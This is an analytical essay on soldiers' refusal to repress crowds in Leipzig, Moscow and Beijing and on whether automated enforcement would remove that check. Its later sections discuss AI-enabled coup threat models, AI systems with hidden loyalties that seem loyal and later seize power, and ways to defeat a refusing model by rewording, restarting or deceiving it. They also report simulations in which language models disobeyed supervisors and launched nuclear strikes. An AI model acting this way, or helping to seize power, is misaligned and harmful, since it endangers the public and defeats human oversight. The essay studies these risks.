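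This helps explain why the same Leipzig police used force on 2 and 7 October but not on 9 October, a question the comparative theories left open. A company of riot police did not depend much on whether the militia turned up when it faced a few thousand people, but it did when it faced 70,000. However, Straßenburg's stated reason was the size of the crowd. He did not say that he expected his men to refuse, and truncheons could have failed against so many people even if every policeman had been willing to use them. Dragu and Lupu's mechanism may have added to his doubts, but his report does not show that it did.

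*Functionaries of Repression* (2025) models an official who disagrees with his government and must decide whether to suppress a protest. He defies his orders when he can claim that nobody could have controlled the protest, and data on Russian officials' handling of protests in 2017 and 2018 support this. Police chiefs' telephone reports to Berlin are therefore hard to interpret, because a chief who secretly sympathised with the marchers would have said the same thing as one who saw that he could not stop them.

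A ruler might prevent defections by acting early. In *Repressive agent defections* (2019), rulers have a reason to repress partly because it makes their own position look safer, which discourages their agents from defecting. By leaving Yeltsin free on the first morning, the Emergency Committee gave its own officers a reason to doubt it. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, explain why a government might wait anyway. It has an incentive to delay while the threat of punishment still deters people. If protesters can't see clearly how many others have joined, the government may wait even longer to keep them uncertain, and the crowd may grow until the threat no longer works. This fits Moscow on 20 August better than Leipzig, where the police had already attacked twice.

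Strong security forces create dangers of their own. *Preventive Repression* models security agents who can use their position either to gain political influence at the ruler's expense or to enrich themselves. Gorbachev faced a severe form of the first problem in August 1991.

### Where the models fail to predict

A model with two or three equilibria does not determine which one will occur. Some theorists try to resolve this with "global games", in which every player has slightly different private information about how strong the regime is. Malis and Smith (2022) note that several equilibria return when public information is sufficiently precise, because people can then coordinate on rebelling or on staying at home. In their own model, a foreign power's diplomatic support for the government helps determine which equilibrium occurs. The broadcasts and crowds that make Moscow a good illustration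 were also public information, which makes outcomes hardest to predict when it is precise.

The Christian Science Monitor's *What's the tipping point for revolution?* compares Leipzig in 1989 with Tehran in 2009, where similar protests ended very differently. A theorist could explain the difference by saying that the security forces expected each other to hold back in Leipzig and to obey in Tehran. That may be true, but it is as circular as some of the comparative theories, because nobody measured the Leipzig forces' expectations beforehand. The payoffs in the worked example are also guesses that cannot be checked against archives. Kuran's theory at least explains its own failure to predict, since it holds that the relevant preferences are hidden.

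Singh can test his theory statistically, but only indirectly. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out that the quantitative support comes from two patterns, that coups by senior officers succeed more often and that past outcomes are linked to later ones. Senior officers also command more troops, so the first pattern would appear even if force decided coups. Beth Rabinowitz, reviewing the book for The Strategy Bridge, objects similarly to Singh's account of a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, which he presents as nearly succeeding through good messaging. The attempt collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

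Orbach's counterexamples concern what makes a claim of victory believable. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to kill Hitler assured colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once the radio announced that he was alive, even former supporters began to abandon the plot, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not fight against him. In Tokyo in February 1936 the rebels seemed better placed than their opponents until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In both cases officers were guessing what others would do, as Singh's theory requires, but they based their guesses on a shared ideology, which Singh treats as unimportant. Turkey in 2016 poses a different problem. The plotters seized a television station and announced their victory, and President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's telephone.

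The lawyer Kenneth Anderson (2016) adds that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy. Ghanaian officers in the 1970s had lived through several coups, but Soviet officers in 1991 had no comparable experience, so conclusions from Singh's seven Ghanaian cases may not apply to Moscow.

*The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019) presents a rival model in which repression can stop even when soldiers are reliable, because rulers with moderate capacity to repress may choose to allow open opposition. Krenz's order of 3 November against using firearms at demonstrations could be a decision of this kind, but it could equally reflect his doubts about the police.

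### How conscience enters

Coordination models can include conscience with one more term. Suppose that taking part in a massacre lowers a unit's payoff by m, whoever wins. The threshold for obeying becomes (b + c + m) / (a + b + c + d). With the original payoffs, an m of 2 raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, so the unit must be more confident that others will obey before it does. When m exceeds 6, the threshold exceeds 1, and the unit refuses even if it is certain that the attack will succeed.

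A few people who will refuse whatever others do can matter far beyond their numbers. In the row of ten officers, nobody refuses without the man whose threshold is 0. If a plan needs four forces and three of them believe the fourth will refuse, those three should stay away even if they have no scruples, because they expect the plan to fail. Conscience could have worked this way in Moscow even if most of the officers there felt little of it, provided that rumours of Alpha's refusal reached the other units.

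Shadmehr and Boleslavsky model a government choosing whether to repress activists or give in to them while an ordinary citizen observes. Their model has several equilibria, so social norms can also help determine which one occurs. If an army has a well-known tradition of not firing on its own people, each officer has a reason to expect restraint from the rest. This may be the practical value of such traditions, even where individual officers don't share them.

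Singh's theory also makes a moral assumption. Sutton observes that it works only if officers on both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their political beliefs. His interviewees said they were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, which is a moral reason as well as a practical one, though it protects soldiers and not the crowd.

Xu Qinxian's refusal is the hardest to explain with a pure coordination game. He relayed the order himself, so he can hardly have been counting on others to refuse, and his superiors were certain to punish him if the operation went ahead. In the example's terms, p was close to 1 and d was large, so only a very large m could have made him refuse.

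## Would automated enforcement remove the check?

The Chinese army entered Beijing without Xu Qinxian because his superiors had other officers willing to lead it. The argument about automated enforcement extends this reasoning to everyone below him. If machines could do the work of soldiers and policemen, a ruler could replace anyone who might refuse and would no longer have to worry about what they thought of his orders. The argument has five steps.

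1. Repression on a large scale needs many people.
2. Some of them sometimes hold back.
3. Their restraint can change what happens.
4. Machines could replace these people and would not hold back.
5. Nothing else would restrain a ruler in the same way.

Historical evidence bears on the first three. The last two are predictions, and most of the disagreement is about them.

### How the argument developed

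The idea that computers offer perfect obedience is old. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer commands inside a computer program.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the idea to real weapons. The organisation wanted states to ban weapons that choose when to kill without human input, and most of its case concerned the laws of war. In one short paragraph, it called such weapons "perfect tools of repression for autocrats", arguing that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots would not identify with their victims. It gave no historical examples there. The same chapter quotes the writer Krishnan's claim that most people would rather die than kill somebody,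 which is hard to believe after Vilnius and Beijing. A weaker claim would be enough for the argument, since a ruler may hesitate even if only some of his soldiers are unreliable.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats soldiers' discretion as part of a wider theory of why states serve their citizens. States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so even autocrats have had to take some account of what people want. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Security forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and because units and individuals can refuse particular orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints and to help governments stop protests before they grow. This could happen without anyone planning it, since governments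 might automate simply to keep up with rivals, save money and get more predictable officials.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate attempts to seize power. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. According to the paper, there is broad disagreement about whether and when such systems will exist, but many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within five or ten years. A head of state could then staff an army with systems loyal to him alone. An AI company's leaders could build hidden loyalties into systems that other institutions later adopt, or keep the most powerful systems for themselves. After a successful coup, the new ruler could also replace his own supporters with AI systems. The Emergency Committee could not have done this,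 since its members needed one another and their deputies throughout.

The three works therefore address different threats. Human Rights Watch is concerned with an autocrat who wants to stay in power, Kulveit and colleagues with a government that drifts away from its citizens, and Forethought with a small group that takes over a state, possibly a democracy. Loyal machines would worsen all three threats, but a safeguard against one may do little against another.

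### The self-firing devices on the inner-German border

East Germany had already installed machines that killed without a guard deciding to fire. From late 1970 it fixed SM-70 devices to the fence along about 440 kilometres of its border with West Germany. Each was a directional mine, a cone containing explosive and about 80 steel cubes. It fired along the fence when something disturbed a tripwire. Many people in the West imagined that the devices were automatic guns that found their own targets. Birds, deer and falling branches regularly set them off.

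According to Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*, the SM-70 devices pointed into East German territory, and the state denied that they existed. Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner whose release West Germany had bought, dismantled one on 30 March 1976 to prove they were real. A Stasi squad shot him dead on 30 April when he went back for another.

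The number of people the SM-70 killed is uncertain. A table by Berlin prosecutors, which the schoolbook publisher Klett reprints, counts 169 violent deaths at the border after 13 August 1961, of which border forces caused 136 and mine explosions 33. It does not separate the SM-70 from buried mines. Of the deaths border forces caused, 86 were in Berlin, where the state did not use the SM-70. If no mine deaths happened there either, mines of all kinds caused 33 of the 83 deaths on the inner-German border, or about 40 per cent. The table's counts are minimums, because East Germany kept border incidents secret. A European Court of Human Rights text from 2001, which the MELA Project (2019) reproduces, gives an official toll of 264 for the whole border and cites another count of 938.

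On 5 October 1983 Honecker announced that the state would dismantle the devices. Chronik der Mauer puts their number at about 60,000 and says the last were removed by 31 December 1984, and the landmines by 1 July 1985. It attributes the decision to a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons, which took effect for East Germany on 2 December 1983 and banned the use of mines and booby-traps against civilians.

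The convention explains the timing, but probably not the whole decision. East Germany had made other human rights commitments and still shot fugitives until 1989. According to other accounts, West Germany made removing the devices a condition for closer economic relations when East Germany badly needed hard currency. Honecker also considered the devices expensive and bad for the country's image, and he hoped to replace them with an electronic border system that the state couldn't afford at the time.

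The devices are good evidence that a machine removes discretion at the point of action. The guard who killed Chris Gueffroy aimed at his feet first, and other guards may have missed on purpose or looked away. A tripwire could do none of these things. But the devices are also evidence that a ruler can be restrained by something other than soldiers' refusal. East Germany removed them because of a treaty, bad publicity and a need for foreign money, although this took thirteen years and did not stop the guards from shooting. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a state with plenty of income from automated industry would be less vulnerable to such pressure.

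The Berlin crossings never had such devices, so when the crowds arrived on 9 November the state depended on men like Jäger. His officers had heard Schabowski's announcement and could see who was in front of them, neither of which would have stopped a tripwire from triggering a device.

### Four units, some of them machines

A small calculation shows how much difference a few machines could make. Suppose an attack needs at least three of four units, and each unit independently joins with a probability of 0.5. Of the sixteen equally likely combinations, four have exactly three units joining and one has all four, so the attack goes ahead with a probability of 5/16, or about 31 per cent.

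Now the ruler replaces one unit with a machine that always obeys. He needs two of the remaining three units, and the probability rises to 1/2. With two machines he needs only one of the two human units, and it rises to 3/4. With three machines the attack is certain, even if the last human unit refuses.

Real units do not decide independently. They watch the same broadcasts and face the same crowd, and Alpha's officers reportedly heard one another decline. To allow for this, suppose the forces are firm on half of all nights, when each unit joins with a probability of 0.9, and wavering on the other half, when each joins with a probability of 0.1. Each unit still joins half the time overall.

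| Units that are machines | Attack goes ahead if units decide independently | Attack goes ahead if units tend to waver together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 48% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 75% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

If soldiers tend to waver together, the first two machines change little, because when they do, the ruler can find hardly anyone to fill the remaining place. The third machine removes the restraint completely. A country could therefore automate half of its forces without much changing what its rulers could do, and the next machine it bought could matter more than all the earlier ones.

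This calculation holds soldiers' willingness fixed, but machines would also affect what soldiers expect other units to do. In the earlier coordination example, joining a successful attack is worth 2 and joining a failed one is worth −3, while refusing is worth 1 if the attack fails and −4 if it succeeds. Suppose a unit thinks each of the other human units has an even chance of joining. With no machines, joining is worth −0.5 on average and refusing about 0.4, so the unit refuses. If one of the other units is a machine, joining is worth 0.75 and refusing −0.25, so the unit joins.

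The machines replace some soldiers and give the rest more reason to join. With two machines, joining guarantees success and gives a human unit a higher payoff whatever the other human unit does. Only conscience could then hold the unit back. If conscience lowers its payoff from taking part in a massacre by more than 1, it will still refuse as long as it expects the other human unit to refuse. If it expects the other unit to join, the reduction would have to exceed 6, because refusing would no longer save anyone and would still bring a court martial.

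The example assumes that any three units are enough for an attack, but in Moscow the planners gave each force its own task. If an attack needs all four units and they decide independently, the probability that it goes ahead is 1/16 without machines, 1/4 if machines replace two units and 1/2 if they replace three, because the last human unit can still stop the attack by refusing. How quickly automation removes the check therefore depends on whether machines can do every necessary job, including awkward ones such as searching rooms and making arrests.

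### Most forces obey anyway

One objection is that the check is already weak. Police charged crowds in Leipzig on 2 and 7 October, Alpha attacked in Vilnius, and Syria's army fired on Syrians for years. In Stephan and Chenoweth's model, a nonviolent campaign had roughly a one-in-four chance of a major defection. On that estimate, most rulers facing such campaigns already get the obedience that machines would provide.

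Counting defections understates the effect of possible refusal, because rulers sometimes don't give orders they expect their men to refuse. Automated enforcement would make little difference where troops obey willingly, but a great deal of difference in the rare cases, including the worst ones, where a ruler wants something so extreme that even loyal officers balk.

Soldiers' emotions also cause violence that nobody ordered. Ahbe thought that the Leipzig police had turned their fear of 2 October into aggression by 7 October. Human Rights Watch sees some merit in the claim that robots would be free of fear and rage. A machine that uses force only on command might have beaten fewer people in East Berlin on the anniversary. Under a leadership that wants restraint, such a machine could be better than frightened policemen. But the check is supposed to work when the leadership does not want restraint,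 and a machine's lack of fear and rage would not help the crowd then.

A related objection is that Straßenburg may have been right when he told Berlin that he could not stop the Leipzig march. If so, the size of the crowd protected the marchers more than any policeman's scruples did. Automation threatens this protection too, if machines can control crowds that exhaust or overwhelm people. It might also keep crowds small. Some protesters go out because they trust conscripts not to shoot, and they would have no reason to trust a machine in the same way.

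### The people behind the machines

Machines need people to design, buy, repair and direct them, and these people could refuse as well. East Germany seems to have taken this risk seriously. Stasi-Mediathek records that a single state factory near Dessau made the SM-70, and that the Stasi kept it under surveillance for that reason. The state also vetted the border soldiers and placed informers among them. The devices made the state less dependent on border guards, but it still had to worry about the loyalty of the chemical workers who made them.

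Factory workers are poorly placed to act as the check that soldiers were in 1989. Refusals worked when they came late and close to the target, leaving superiors no time to find substitutes. A factory worker refuses months or years before anybody uses the weapon and may not know how the state will use it. Unlike the conscript who wept in Leipzig, the worker doesn't see the crowd. Technicians who went on strike during a crisis would be closer to the event, but machines that are already working may run for days without them. Forethought adds that AI systems could eventually take over design and production, which would also remove potential whistleblowers.

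Present-day systems are a long way from fully automated enforcement. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six that governments have deployed or tried out: licence-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain, the Dutch SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. These systems mostly find, flag or rank people, and officials, police or soldiers act on the results. The comparison relies on public information about systems that are partly secret, so it has gaps.

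Sania and colleagues found that AI greatly reduces the labour and cost of watching a population, so fewer people are in a position to object. They also found that where rules require a person to check the system's output, weak compliance by users can make the rule meaningless. These problems appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. Someone who could refuse but approves whatever appears on the screen is not a safeguard.

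Surveillance alone might not remove the check, judging by Moscow. The KGB officers who let their detention orders lapse already knew where to go but lacked the will to make the arrests. Better surveillance might still have helped their superiors notice sooner that they were stalling. If so, automation could at first expose reluctant officers rather than replace them. Stalling works because superiors can't tell it apart from delays caused by traffic or fuel shortages, and a system that tracks every vehicle would make those excuses harder to believe.

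### Obedient machines and coups

Refusal is not always good for the public. Soldiers who refuse to shoot can go on to seize power themselves, as happened in Madagascar. Machines that always obeyed the legitimate government would rule out that kind of coup.

Automated tank divisions that accepted orders only with the president's authorisation could have stopped the 1991 Moscow coup by staying in their barracks. But the plotters had isolated Gorbachev at Foros and taken over his powers, so they might well have obtained his codes. The machines would then have obeyed them without the hesitation that ruined the actual coup.

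Automation therefore shifts the contest from persuading soldiers to controlling the command system. This helps a government that keeps control of the system, whether elected or not, and makes losing control more dangerous. In 1991 the plotters controlled the ministries, state television and the chain of command, but they failed, partly because men lower down waited to see who would win. An automated force could not give a country the extra two or three days that this waiting provided.

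### Machines that decline unlawful orders

If the trouble with machines is that they obey, designers could build some that refuse certain orders. Forethought recommends rules that AI systems must follow the law and must refuse to help with coups, along with outside audits for hidden loyalties. It does not expect blind loyalty by default, because it foresees pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, and close scrutiny of those that armies and governments use. It worries more about gaps in the rules. In one of its scenarios, designers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first. In another, a company's AI system refuses illegal instructions but carries out unethical ones, some of which later make a coup possible.

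East Germany and Moscow illustrate how hard it would be to draft rules for a law-abiding machine. East Germany's criminal code protected soldiers who refused plainly unlawful orders, yet its guards went on shooting fugitives. A machine trained on the state's practice would have learned to shoot. In August 1991 the Emergency Committee had a decree signed by the vice president, and Yeltsin had a decree declaring it void. The machine would have needed a rule for choosing between them. It could do nothing whenever two authorities conflict, as many officers did, but then anyone with a plausible title could stop an army by issuing a counter-order.

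Kolt raises a further problem with legal alignment, his term for designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods. AI systems are likely to help write, interpret and enforce the law that is supposed to bind them. Rulers have often changed the law to suit themselves, and a machine that refuses only unlawful orders does not protect against a ruler who controls what counts as lawful.

#### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

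In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude AI models to behave. In it, Anthropic argues that people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that advanced AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure requires and to refuse to help, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

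The constitution allows Claude to refuse openly as a matter of conscience, but not to sabotage a task, secretly hold back effort or resist correction by the people responsible for it. In the terms used for Moscow, this rules out stalling and changing sides. Anthropic has a good reason for the restriction, since developers could not trust or repair a system that deceived them. But most of the officers who held back in Moscow were stalling, and they avoided punishment because nobody could prove it. With open refusal, a ruler knows at once that he needs a different machine.

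Critics can point out that the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, while a military customer is likely to want a specialised model, which may not fully follow it. Anthropic also wrote the constitution, trains the model and can change both. East Germany's criminal code showed that a written commitment is not evidence of conduct. The American government soon raised a democratic objection as well, that a private company should not decide which lawful orders an army's equipment will carry out.

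#### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

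The dispute tested a supplier's refusal, not a model's. The people behind the technology held back, openly and at considerable cost. The dispute also shows how easily a government can look for a substitute. Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. If those limits are as strong as OpenAI claimed, the two companies' positions reinforced each other, as the stalling units did in Moscow. If they are weaker, Anthropic's position resembles Xu's.

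#### How often a machine would have to refuse

The example of the four units also shows how often a machine would have to refuse. Suppose three of the units run the same AI system, so that they all refuse or all obey. If they refuse, the attack fails, because one human unit is not enough. To restrain the ruler as well as four independent human units did, the system would have to refuse 11 times in 16, or about 69 per cent of the time. A system that reliably recognised and refused orders to attack could easily do better than people.

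But the ruler can reword the order and try again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, ten attempts give him a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. Soldiers also face repeated pressure, as Xu did when colleagues tried to persuade him through the night, but they remember the earlier requests and can warn others. An operator may be able to restart a machine so that it has no record of what he asked before. He could also describe the protesters as armed attackers. The riot police in Leipzig had heard much the same about the marchers, but some stopped believing it when they saw the crowd. A machine would depend on its sensors and on whatever information its commanders chose to give it.

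Asking a model in conversation whether it would fire on protesters tells us about as little as asking soldiers in a questionnaire. A better test would hide the unlawful purpose among ordinary tasks, as real superiors do, and measure whether the model still refused after repeated requests and false descriptions of the crowd. It would also have to use the version of the model the army had bought.

### The danger of a machine that can disobey

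Letting a machine refuse orders creates a different risk, because it may refuse the wrong ones or go beyond refusing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two sets of simulations of international crises involving language models. In Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models acted as national decision-makers. All of them escalated conflicts to some degree, and in rare cases most of them chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models and found that some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

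These were text simulations using models older than those now in use, so they are weak evidence of how a real weapon would behave. They do show that disobedience doesn't always mean restraint. A soldier who ignores an order usually does less than his superior asked, but the models in these tests did more.

Human Rights Watch warns that robots would have to follow any order, however inhumane, but a few pages later its report quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that a truly autonomous system might make choices its programmers did not predict. These claims could be true of different machines, though an unpredictable machine would be a poor tool for an autocrat as well as a danger to everyone else. The argument that automation would remove the check assumes that the machines can be controlled. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that AI officials would not challenge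 authority "if successfully controlled". Forethought also considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that appear loyal and later take power themselves.

A designer could allow a machine to decline but never to act on its own initiative. This would have prevented the simulated strikes, and it is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude. But as Kobets told the Russian deputies, holding back from a bloody order might turn out to be the crime. A machine guarding a parliament might decline to defend it because the attackers had persuaded it that the defenders were the plotters. If every unit ran the same system, one such mistake would disarm all of them at once, whereas four human commanders would probably have made different mistakes.

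This is a reason to divide control instead of relying on one well-designed machine. Forethought proposes that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of them to stage a coup. In the example, a commander limited to two automated units would still need at least one human unit. If the units decided independently, the attack would still go ahead 75 per cent of the time, so this check is weaker than the one four human units provide. The limit resembles the two-signature rule that Shaposhnikov introduced after August 1991.

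Someone would have to enforce the limit against the people it is meant to restrain. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. It puts more hope in safeguards that one person cannot switch off, such as restrictions that a supplier builds into the technology and oversight by other branches of government. A legislature is better able to insist on such rules while the army still consists mainly of people.
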